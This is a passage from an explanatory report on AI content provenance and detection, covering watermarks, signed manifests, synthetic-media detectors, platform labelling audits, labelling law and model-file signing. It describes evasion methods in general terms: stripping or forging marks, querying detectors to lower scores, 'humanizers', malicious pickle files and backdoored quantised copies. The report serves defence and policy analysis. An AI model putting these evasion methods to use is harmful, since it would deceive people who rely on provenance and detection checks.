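| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | High (16 outcomes) |
| No matching manifest in the file, but a watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | High (4 outcomes) |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but no hash match | Low, because the content has probably changed |
| Only a fingerprint match | Lowest, and a person needs to compare the files |
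| No match of any kind | None |

Some outcomes are much more common than others, so one in three is not a success rate. Most files today have no manifest, watermark or fingerprint on record and would fall into the bottom row.

All 20 high-confidence outcomes depend on an exact hash match, and a fingerprint alone never produces one. Young and colleagues ask for human review even when a fingerprint finds a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. This seems overcautious, since a matching hash should identify the file however the checker found the manifest.

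A manifest holds a detailed record but is easy to remove. A watermark is harder to remove, but it has room for little more than an identifier and cannot show that the rest of the picture is unchanged. Linking them makes up for both weaknesses. Suppose a website strips the manifest from an AI-generated image but leaves the image unchanged. A checker can use the watermark to find the stored manifest, the signature to see who made the image, and the hash to confirm that this is the same image. If a forger copies the watermark to a different picture, it will lead to the same manifest, but the hash won't match.

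The hash also no longer matches after harmless resizing or compression. The watermark may still lead to the right record, but the checker can no longer be certain that nobody has meaningfully changed the picture. A journalist could then compare the picture with the thumbnail in the manifest, if the manifest includes one.

### Making real media look fake, and the reverse

Young and colleagues use the term *reversal attack* for an attempt to make authentic content appear synthetic, or vice versa. One example is the trivial AI edit to a real photograph described earlier. A watermark can make this attack more effective, because the editing tool may mark the picture as AI output even if it changed only a small patch of sky. A checker that reads only the watermark would then report an AI image, while one that also retrieves the manifest can show how small the edit was.

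The forged camera capture described earlier is a reversal in the other direction. If the attacker strips the watermark first, the defence still depends on validators rejecting the attacker's certificate.

An attacker can cast doubt on a real photograph without altering the file. They can feed it into an AI system, get a similar image back, and point to a correct finding that the new image is synthetic. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real file is fake. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and that companies give forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. Limiting public results this way would prevent many misleading labels, but for now it would also leave the public with no result for most files.

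### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Young and colleagues regard the watermark check as unnecessary once a manifest has passed validation. In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues showed that a checker who stops there can miss that an image was AI-generated. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and prepared seven versions of each. One version had neither a watermark nor a manifest, one had only a watermark, and one had a watermark and a manifest that disclosed the use of AI. The other four had a watermark and a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo program. Three of these four had gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing.

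The misleading manifests were cryptographically valid. They left out the statement that AI had made the picture, which the C2PA specification doesn't require signers to include. When the researchers submitted one of these files to the public Content Credentials checking tool, it displayed the image as human-edited. The tool warned only that it didn't recognise the issuer of their homemade certificate, and a certificate from a trusted authority would have removed that warning.

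The researchers' joint check flags a file if its valid manifest doesn't mention AI but the picture carries an AI watermark. It classified all 3,500 files correctly, including the 2,000 contradictory ones. However, the researchers used one particularly robust watermark, controlled both the signing and the detection, and didn't have anyone try to remove the mark. They also included no signed photographs from real cameras, so the study didn't directly measure how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine photograph.

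If an attacker removes the watermark first, the joint check will treat the file as ordinary signed content. If an attacker instead adds a forged AI watermark to a genuine signed photograph, the check will flag the photograph as fake. A contradiction between the watermark and the signature is therefore a good reason to investigate a file, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

The two teams disagree less than it seems, because they consider different cases. Young and colleagues mainly describe images that a trusted company generated and signed in its own data centre, where the signer knows how the image was made. Nemecek and colleagues imitate the manifests of an editing program that receives an image from elsewhere. Skipping the watermark check is reasonable when the signer generated the image, but risky when the image came from somewhere else.

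Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require signing software to check for a watermark before it issues a manifest. This would catch an honest mistake before it became a signed record. But every editing program would then need access to many companies' watermark decoders, including the ones Google keeps private. Wider access would also give attackers more chances to study the decoders.

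## How well can detectors recognise synthetic media without a mark?

In 2026 tests, the best detectors caught nearly all cloned voices and most text that AI wrote from scratch, but they missed many of the AI-generated images and most of the videos that resemble what circulates online. Routine processing or deliberate disguise can sharply reduce accuracy in all four media.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected AI images that had circulated online, many of them in support of a false claim, and real photographs of similar subjects. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) put video clips from recent generators through the compression that social platforms apply. Podonos runs a leaderboard for audio detectors, and the winning company reported the October results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). *Why AI Detection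 Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) ran two commercial text detectors on research abstracts and on AI rewrites of them.

| Medium | Items | Share of synthetic items caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (Yu and colleagues) | 600 AI-generated or edited, 638 real | 15.5–37.7% for ten visual detectors; 60% for the best general AI model | 1.7–26.5%; 1.6% |
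| Video (Liu and colleagues) | 10,000, about 70% of them AI-generated or edited | 14.1% for the best of 18 detectors | Fixed at 1% |
| Audio (Podonos) | 4,524 | Nearly 100% for the two winners among 28 systems | 0.1% |
| Text (Karr and colleagues) | 642 abstracts, with three AI rewrites of each | About 97% (Pangram) and 85% (GPTZero) when AI wrote the abstract from scratch | 0 of 306 abstracts from 2013–15 |

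The scores differ between rows partly because some tests were harder than others. Yu and Liu and their colleagues set out to build difficult collections, while the audio row gives only the winners' scores.

### What a detector learns from

Developers usually train a detector on many real and synthetic examples, and it learns whatever differences separate the two groups. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) lists several clues: edges where software blended a new face into a frame, odd patterns in the fine detail, unnatural motion, and skin that lacks the slight colour changes caused by blood flow. Many generators leave faint patterns in the fine detail when they enlarge a small internal image to full size.

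Such clues depend on how a particular generator works, so a new generator may not produce them. Researchers often measure the effect with the *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the older face detectors in the review, a widely used model called Xception averaged an AUC of 0.95 on data like its training data and 0.77 on other collections.

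*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 253,200 images, half real and half from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Most of the 15 detectors tested as released scored close to 50%, and three missed at least 99.8% of the generated images. The researchers then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from the collection. The best one, their own design, reached 88.5% accuracy on the rest, catching 87.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 10.3% of the real images. But on two other collections, no retrained detector got above 70%. One fell from 87.1% to 52.3%, which suggests it had partly learned peculiarities of the first collection.

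Some developers report much better results. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) presents a detector that scored 95–98% on images gathered online, where most rivals managed 46–75%. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.93 on 14 recent generators. Both papers test their own detectors on existing collections, and Yu and colleagues give a reason for caution. One of the detectors they trained averaged 95% across eight earlier collections but only 61% on theirs. (These two figures are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images accepted.)

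### Images: small edits and outside knowledge

Yu and colleagues searched news reports, fact-checks and social media posts for images whose origin someone had documented, so they didn't need a detector to find them. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems tested could tell the edited photograph from the original.

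The collection includes 20 edited pictures with known originals. For 17 of them, most detectors classified both the edit and the original as real. This is probably because a small edit leaves most of the picture as the camera recorded it, so a detector that scores the whole image is scoring mainly genuine detail.

On average, general-purpose AI models caught 52% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 6% of the photographs, compared with 28% and 12% for the specialised visual detectors. The general-purpose models can use knowledge of events. For example, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

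They also use captions and visible AI labels. When the researchers cropped 126 images to remove the surrounding post, the general models' detection rate fell by an average of 13 percentage points. The rate fell most on posts where the crop removed both an AI label and text describing the claim. Using these clues is sensible, but a careful forger won't leave an AI label on the picture. Some models' training data may also have included the images or the fact-checks.

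### Video: what compression removes

To separate the effect of new generators from that of compression, Liu and colleagues tested four detectors on an older benchmark, on their own clips before compression, and on the same clips after up to 30 rounds of compression. WaveRep, which looks for traces in fine detail, had an AUC of 0.98 on the older benchmark and 0.93 on the new clips before compression, but was close to guessing after five rounds. Video compression discards faint detail that viewers barely notice, including the traces WaveRep needs.

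Other detectors had different weaknesses. Skyra-RL, which reasons about the content of a scene, fell from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression. D3, which measures how motion changes from frame to frame, was never accurate, but compression had little effect on its score, which stayed near 0.69 throughout.

About 60% of the clips in the main test had gone through at least five rounds of simulated reposting. That is reasonable for a viral video but too harsh for one a witness sends directly to a newsroom. Liu and colleagues also tested only detectors with public code, so commercial products may do better.

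The errors were common in footage that matters to journalists. At its standard setting, D3 wrongly flagged 44% of real videos as fake. Its false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on clips with camera effects, such as a lens moving in and out of focus, than on ordinary real clips. Skyra-RL and a similar detector missed more fakes when the clips showed war, crime or disasters. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality and chaotic motion of real footage of such events, which make fakes with the same flaws look plausible.

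*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in tests on 17,886 clips, some from commercial generators. At a 5% false positive rate, seven traditional detectors caught an average of 2.8–7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging videos at random would have caught 5%. AI models trained specifically to detect synthetic video caught 46%, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated sharing on social media.

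People are an unreliable fallback for detectors. Reviewers in the same study recognised 53% of the clips from commercial generators as synthetic. In Liu and colleagues' smaller test of 22 clips, AI specialists did no better than undergraduates.

### Audio: high scores and a trap in the training data

In the Podonos test, two systems from Neural Defend tied for first place with three errors each. Podonos keeps the correct answers private, which makes it harder for a company to tune its product to the test. There is less independent evidence from other tests. Neural Defend's companion paper, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), covers ten public test sets, and outsiders had published results for commercial detectors on only one of them.

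Audio detectors also have trouble with new material. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, open-source detectors trained on older academic recordings lost about half their AUC on audio that circulated in 2024. The paper reports that human listeners have a success rate of about 69% in recognising current synthetic speech.

*Neural codecs* make detection harder. These programs compress speech into a short code and use a neural network to rebuild the sound. Many voice-cloning systems use the same kind of network for their last step, so a genuine recording compressed this way can carry some of the same traces as a cloned voice.

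Some developers have unintentionally made this worse. They lacked enough samples from commercial voice generators, so they passed real speech through a codec and labelled the result as fake for training. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained this way were the most fragile under codec compression and more often mistook real compressed speech for fake. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that errors rose as compression got heavier. With two of the codecs they tested, detectors mainly got worse at recognising real speech.

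### Text: who gets accused

Some text detectors, such as Pangram, learn from examples of human and AI writing. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable the words are to a language model.

Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of Karr and colleagues' 306 original abstracts from 2013–15, before modern chatbots existed, as AI-generated. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by either product on 200 human-written texts, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates on application essays submitted before ChatGPT's release.

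These results apply to two leading products when only high-confidence AI verdicts are counted. The admissions study found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts as AI. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), accuracy was 0.98 for Pangram, 0.91 for GPTZero and 0.90 for Originality.ai, which tended to label human text as AI. Even a false positive rate of 0.5% would produce 100 false accusations at a university that checked 20,000 human-written essays.

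People who write their own work and then polish it with AI may face the greater risk. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags were correct in that AI had changed the wording, but they don't show who supplied the ideas. The test used rewrites, so simple grammar corrections might trigger fewer flags.

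By contrast, both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI versions after these were rewritten with a "humanizer", a program for evading detectors. A student who has AI write an essay and then disguises it may therefore be less likely to be flagged than one who openly uses AI for editing. However, Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized versions still made sense.

Pangram also flagged 15% of the original abstracts from 2023–25, with rates of 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI, so these flags are not proven errors. Texts with more long and academic words tended to score higher, which is a reason not to apply one threshold to every subject. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities also look at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation before deciding that anyone cheated. They studied published abstracts,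 not student essays or disciplinary cases.

### Attacks on detectors

A forger who can query a detector repeatedly can make small changes to a fake and keep those that lower its score. The forger can see from the score whether each change helped, even when the verdict stays the same. Young and colleagues therefore recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries, and returning a verdict without a score.

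Their report for Microsoft gives several figures that need separate readings:

- Accuracy of about 95% for images and videos from known generators, when nobody is trying to fool the detector. The report calls this speculation, based on its team's work with proprietary detectors.
- Precision below 70% for off-the-shelf image detectors on difficult data, from a 2025 paper that the report cites. More than three in ten flags in that test were wrong.
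- Detection below 70%, and in some cases below 30%, when researchers attacked detectors set to give few false alarms. This also comes from cited research.
- A fall in one attack's success rate from 41% to 2% after the team trained the detector on images from the attack. This is Microsoft's own experiment.

The last result shows that a developer can fix a known weakness, but not how the detector would handle an attack it wasn't trained on. Young and colleagues expect the training to stop mainly the less sophisticated attackers.

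### Why a better detector can do more harm

Young and colleagues also describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining errors do more damage. They worry most about fakes that a highly trusted detector classifies as real.

Suppose a newsroom receives 100 fakes. A weak detector misses 30, but the editors distrust it, check everything themselves and catch 25 of those, so five get published. A better detector misses only ten, but the editors trust it and stop checking, so all ten get published. A detector that missed only two would leave the newsroom better off than the weak one, even without manual checks. More accuracy makes each remaining error more dangerous, but total harm rises only if people relax their other checks faster than the detector improves.

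### When a detector is the only option

A detector is often the only automatic check for a file with no watermark or manifest, such as most output from open-weight models. Young and colleagues consider detectors a last resort for files the other methods missed, and the main defence when someone misuses an open-source or custom model.

Investigators can catch more AI images by combining different types of detector. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of the 94 AI images that all ten visual detectors in Yu and colleagues' study had missed. But flagging an image whenever either of two systems flagged it also added false alarms. Adding a visual detector to a general model in this way improved balanced accuracy in only 35 of 80 pairings.

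Detectors are also useful for measuring large collections, where no one has to rely on the verdict for any single item. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. The researchers estimated the detectors' false alarm rate using pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, and their miss rate using collections of known AI text. After correcting for both, they estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

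## Do marks reach the people who see the content?

Marks often don't reach viewers. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 61% of them. The platforms labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the researchers identified among public posts. Laws that took effect in August 2026 require AI companies to mark what their systems generate, but EU law puts a much looser duty on the platforms that would have to show the marks to viewers.

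### Where a mark gets lost

Viewers see a label only if the generator writes a mark into the file, the platform checks for that kind of mark at upload, and the platform displays a label where people will notice it.

Generators and platforms don't always use the same kind of mark. In March 2026, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, compared what Meta AI, OpenAI and Google wrote into their files with what platforms detected. All three generators used IPTC's standard term for AI-generated content. Meta AI put it in the file's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in C2PA manifests that followed different versions of the specification.

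| Platform | Where it appeared to look | What it labelled |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | C2PA manifests only | Everything from OpenAI and Google, nothing from Meta AI |
| Pinterest | Ordinary metadata and the simpler C2PA manifests | Content from OpenAI and Meta AI, but not from Google |
| Instagram | Ordinary metadata only | Some images from Meta AI |

One platform could therefore label a properly marked file while another does not. IPTC recommends that every generator write the term in both places.

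A platform may also read a mark without showing it to anyone. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, an online publication on digital deception, that platforms sometimes used C2PA data only internally. By August 2026, all four platforms in Rijsbosch and colleagues' study showed at least some labels directly on the post, but Instagram and YouTube put other labels only in the description, one or two clicks away.

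Marks can also disappear when people download a post and share it elsewhere. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks. The only ones left were signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read, presumably the watermarks. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to downloaded files. If someone saves a labelled picture from X and posts it on a platform that reads only metadata, that platform will probably find no mark.

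### What the upload tests found

In its October 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of images. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

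Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. LinkedIn and Pinterest would both score about 67% if each company's tools had made about a third of the files and each platform recognised files from two of the three companies. A different mix of generators would have given different scores.

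That is one reason not to read the two audits as a trend. The October sample included content from TikTok's own tool, while the March sample came from only three companies, and the device used for the upload also affected the result. Indicator reports that every platform except Instagram improved. But Google had also begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently, so part of the improvement may have come from Google marking its content better rather than from platforms getting better at reading the marks.

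Rijsbosch and colleagues used more generators but far fewer files. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools and checked for labels after 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17, TikTok ten and X seven, while YouTube labelled five of the eight videos uploaded there. Two of the files, from the generator Luma, carried only a visible watermark. Excluding those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%, even though free methods could detect a mark in every file.

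Instagram labelled both OpenAI files, which suggests that it had started to read marks it ignored in March. YouTube missed the OpenAI video, although it had labelled everything from OpenAI in March. With one or two files per generator, a single miss is weak evidence of a platform's general performance, but it shows that a mark that works one month may not work the next.

### What turns up in the feed

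Upload tests use fresh files with their marks intact. To see what ordinary users encounter, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 recent posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake". Annotators examined a random sample of 500. The platform had labelled a third of the posts they judged to be deepfakes, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

The annotators counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs of it, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing from the sample. They also included realistic fakes made without AI, such as video game footage, which would never have carried an AI company's mark. The 33% therefore measures how well viewers are protected, but isn't a fair measure of how well platforms read marks.

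An earlier audit of feeds, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), found that 58% of the AI content in one TikTok sample and 41% in another had no label. On Instagram, only three of 13 AI posts were labeled, and the browser version didn't display AI labels. Instagram has since fixed this. In the 2025 audits, most labels came from the people who posted the content, and platforms now apply a larger share.

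Because so many files arrive without a readable mark, some platforms now also use detectors. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' published policies, quotes Pinterest as saying that it uses classifiers on images that lack obvious markers. YouTube has an internal detection system that it hasn't described in detail. X began testing automatic detection in November 2026, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026). Such systems can raise false alarms. TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube tell users that they cannot remove an AI label themselves, and only one of the three offers an appeal.

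### What the law requires, and from whom

In EU law, the AI Act covers the making of AI content, and the Digital Services Act covers its distribution. Like the AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act deals with the makers.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers, the companies that develop AI generators and put them on the market | Add machine-readable marks and make the output detectable as AI-generated | Creation, and later detection |
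| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers, who use AI systems professionally | Put a visible label on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest | Publication |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Reduce "systemic risks"; labelling deepfakes is one measure the law suggests | Distribution |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with at least 1 million users | Offer a public tool that recognises content from their own systems | Later detection |

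Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). The duty to label deepfakes doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, which probably covers a large share of those who post AI videos. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube themselves require creators to label realistic AI content, though Instagram's rule doesn't cover images. X has no such requirement.

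Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough there, and very short text needs none. Providers must also offer a free tool for reading their marks. A detector for content that has lost its marks is optional, because such detectors did not yet meet the law's standards. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed this part of the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

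The code includes measures to make marks hard to lose, but it does no more than "encourage" signatories that run a platform to preserve the metadata. The Digital Services Act likewise expects platforms to label deepfakes but doesn't directly oblige them to. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms keep labels on content when people share it again, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most of the platforms don't keep labels on downloaded files. A provider's marks could therefore be lost the first time someone uploads the content, even if the provider complies fully with Article 50.

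China's labelling rules go further, binding content-sharing platforms as well as AI providers. Indicator lists India and South Korea among the countries where AI labelling rules had been approved or were about to take effect by March 2026. IPTC expects laws in California and elsewhere to force platforms to show the marks they receive.

### The tools for reading marks

If a platform doesn't show a mark, a journalist can look for it with the generator company's own tool, if the company offers one. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such tools at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Among the others, only one company's tool recognised all the images from its own generator.

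Indicator considers the missing tools an apparent breach of the law. The breach is clearest under California's act, which had no grace period. In the EU, many of these companies still had until December to make their content detectable. Indicator chose the companies using estimates of web traffic, so a few may fall below California's threshold of 1 million users.

When a company's tool misses an image made by that company's generator, the generator may have failed to add a mark or the tool may have failed to read it. Either way, a journalist checking the image gets no result. Someone who doesn't know where a picture came from may also have to try each company's tool in turn.

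### How labels change what people believe

An AI label describes how a picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether people confuse the two. They showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Twelve posts had AI-generated pictures and twelve had human-made ones, and each set contained six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels. A second saw a label on every AI-generated picture. In another group, one in three posts had the wrong label or wrongly lacked one. Participants then said whether they believed each claim.

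| Post | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated picture | People believed it less |
| True claim, AI-generated picture | People believed it less |
| False claim, human-made picture | People believed it more |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change |

The intended benefit was small. People correctly rejected a false claim 84.9% of the time if its AI-generated picture had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. The side effects slightly outweighed it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones with

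*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of true claims a person believed, *F* is the share of false claims they believed, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means that the person cannot tell true from false at all. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone who believes half of all true claims, that is the difference between believing 32% and 34% of false ones. The drop only just reached statistical significance, so the safest reading is that labels didn't help people judge claims overall.

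Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for "false". The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the task as identifying posts with false claims, which people scrolling through a real feed aren't asked to do. Still, 75.7% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. In the group where every AI-generated picture had a label, 67% thought they had noticed unlabeled ones.

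The extra belief in false claims with human-made pictures suggests that unlabelled content can gain undeserved trust. Real photographs used out of context are a common form of misinformation, and they will never carry an AI label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues expect AI-generated fakes that escape labelling to gain trust in the same way, but their evidence for this is weaker. The group with faulty labels rejected fewer false claims with AI-generated pictures than the group with correct labels, but some of that gap would arise simply because a third of the fakes had lost their warning. Altay and Gilardi's earlier experiment with news headlines found no such effect on unlabelled items.

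Studies of labels on AI-written text have had mixed results. Teng Lin, a doctoral researcher in Beijing, found that labels on AI-written science posts lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. For false claims with pictures, labels had the opposite effect. In an experiment described by PsyPost, AI-written messages about policy proposals shifted readers' support by almost ten percentage points on average, and an AI label didn't stop people from believing them. Labels may also do little to limit a post's reach, since the 2025 audit of TikTok found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content.

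Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study were generally more inclined to doubt true claims than to believe false ones, so the researchers suggest that platforms also find ways to certify authentic material. YouTube already does this for some videos. If C2PA metadata confirms that a camera recorded the footage, YouTube adds "Captured with a camera" to the description, but viewers have to open the description to see it.

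## What does a signed model file prove?

A valid signature on a model proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe or that the signer's account of its training is true. Many people also run converted copies that the developer's signature doesn't cover.

### How a publisher signs a model

A model usually arrives as a folder. The largest files hold the weights, and smaller ones hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Tampering with any of them can change what the model does, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, designed its signing standard to cover the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format:

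1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the whole list with a private key.
3. It saves the list and the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files untouched.

To check the model, the user's software verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, recommends checking right after download and again just before loading the model into memory, since someone could alter the files in between.

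A publisher can sign with an ordinary certificate or use Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. Sigstore ties the signature to an online account, issues a short-lived certificate, and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal. Someone who takes over the account can still sign, but the real owner may notice the entry in the log.

Hashing is the main computation in signing or checking a model file. On ordinary processors, hashing time grows in proportion to the model's size, and the largest models exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls signing and checking at every stage of production impractical on such processors and proposes using graphics chips instead.

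### Who signs, and in whose name

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, though its *Signature verification* page still describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signed models automatically when people uploaded them.

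The name on the signature may not be the developer's. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so the signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but users must trust that NVIDIA got the right weights from Meta. In the Kaggle design, the site both confirms the uploader's identity and arranges the signature, so an attacker who took over the site could probably sign a forged model in someone else's name, although the public log would keep a trace. CoSAI advises developers to sign when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between.

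### Adding claims about data, code and settings

File hashes reveal nothing about how a developer made the model. An attestation can add this, and in-toto, a standard format from software security, ties each statement to the hash of the artefact it describes. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose six claims about training and six about release:

- **Training:** the datasets and how the developer sampled them; the code; the software environment; settings such as the learning rate and random seeds; the hardware; and a record of the run, including its times and a checksum of its logs.
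- **Release:** the model's name and hash; its file format; whether it comes with custom code; the results of security scans; the results of basic tests; and the permissions it needs when running.

The developer would publish some details, such as the training settings, only as hashes. If the developer disclosed the settings later, outsiders could check them against the hash.

Tan and colleagues want organisations to check these claims at a gate, a program that allows, quarantines or blocks each model before anyone uses it. In their example, a team downloads a model with no signer identity, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the files, quarantines them, and prompts for a safer format or better evidence. The paper describes plans to measure the delay and false alarms but reports no results. OpenSSF's format has a place for extra claims, but support for them was in development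 in 2025.

### False records and harmful models

The signer may have recorded something false. CoSAI leaves users to decide which signers to trust, and to trust a signer less after a false claim. That gives a company with a reputation a reason to be honest. But users can respond only after somebody discovers the falsehood, and an attacker with a throwaway account has little to lose. Proving that the recorded training took place requires other methods, which the next section covers.

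A truthful record can describe a harmful model. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data can record the dataset correctly and sign the result. Finding a backdoor requires examining the model itself. Once someone discovers the problem, investigators can use such records to find other models trained on the same data.

### The copy people actually run

People usually *quantise* a model to fit it onto a home computer, storing each weight with fewer bits. The new file has different hashes, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the copy, often a third party, can sign it, but their signature would be just as valid on a copy they had backdoored.

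A more reliable check is to repeat the conversion and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for the information needed to do this in 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantised models. The original weights and other input data appeared to be available in 148 cases, but no repository fully described the software build that did the conversion.

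Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories, but matched only one by following the published descriptions. When they also supplied the number format used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they matched seven of the eight exactly on a PC processor. Better record-keeping could make many of these copies checkable. A near match isn't enough, because honest conversions on different machines can differ slightly, and someone can hide a targeted malicious edit among those differences.

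### Pickle files and safetensors

Model file formats let us directly compare inspecting a file for danger with designing the danger out. *Pickle*, a format built into the programming language Python, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can fetch a function and call it, so a malicious file can run commands on the user's computer as soon as it loads, even if the file is signed.

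A scanner checks a model file for dangerous instructions before the file is loaded. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing scanners and its own on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
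| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files each scanner managed to scan. False alarms are common because harmless models use some of the same functions as attacks. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, uses PickleScan. Qin and colleagues studied popular recent files on the site and found nothing malicious in the 21 it had labelled "unsafe".

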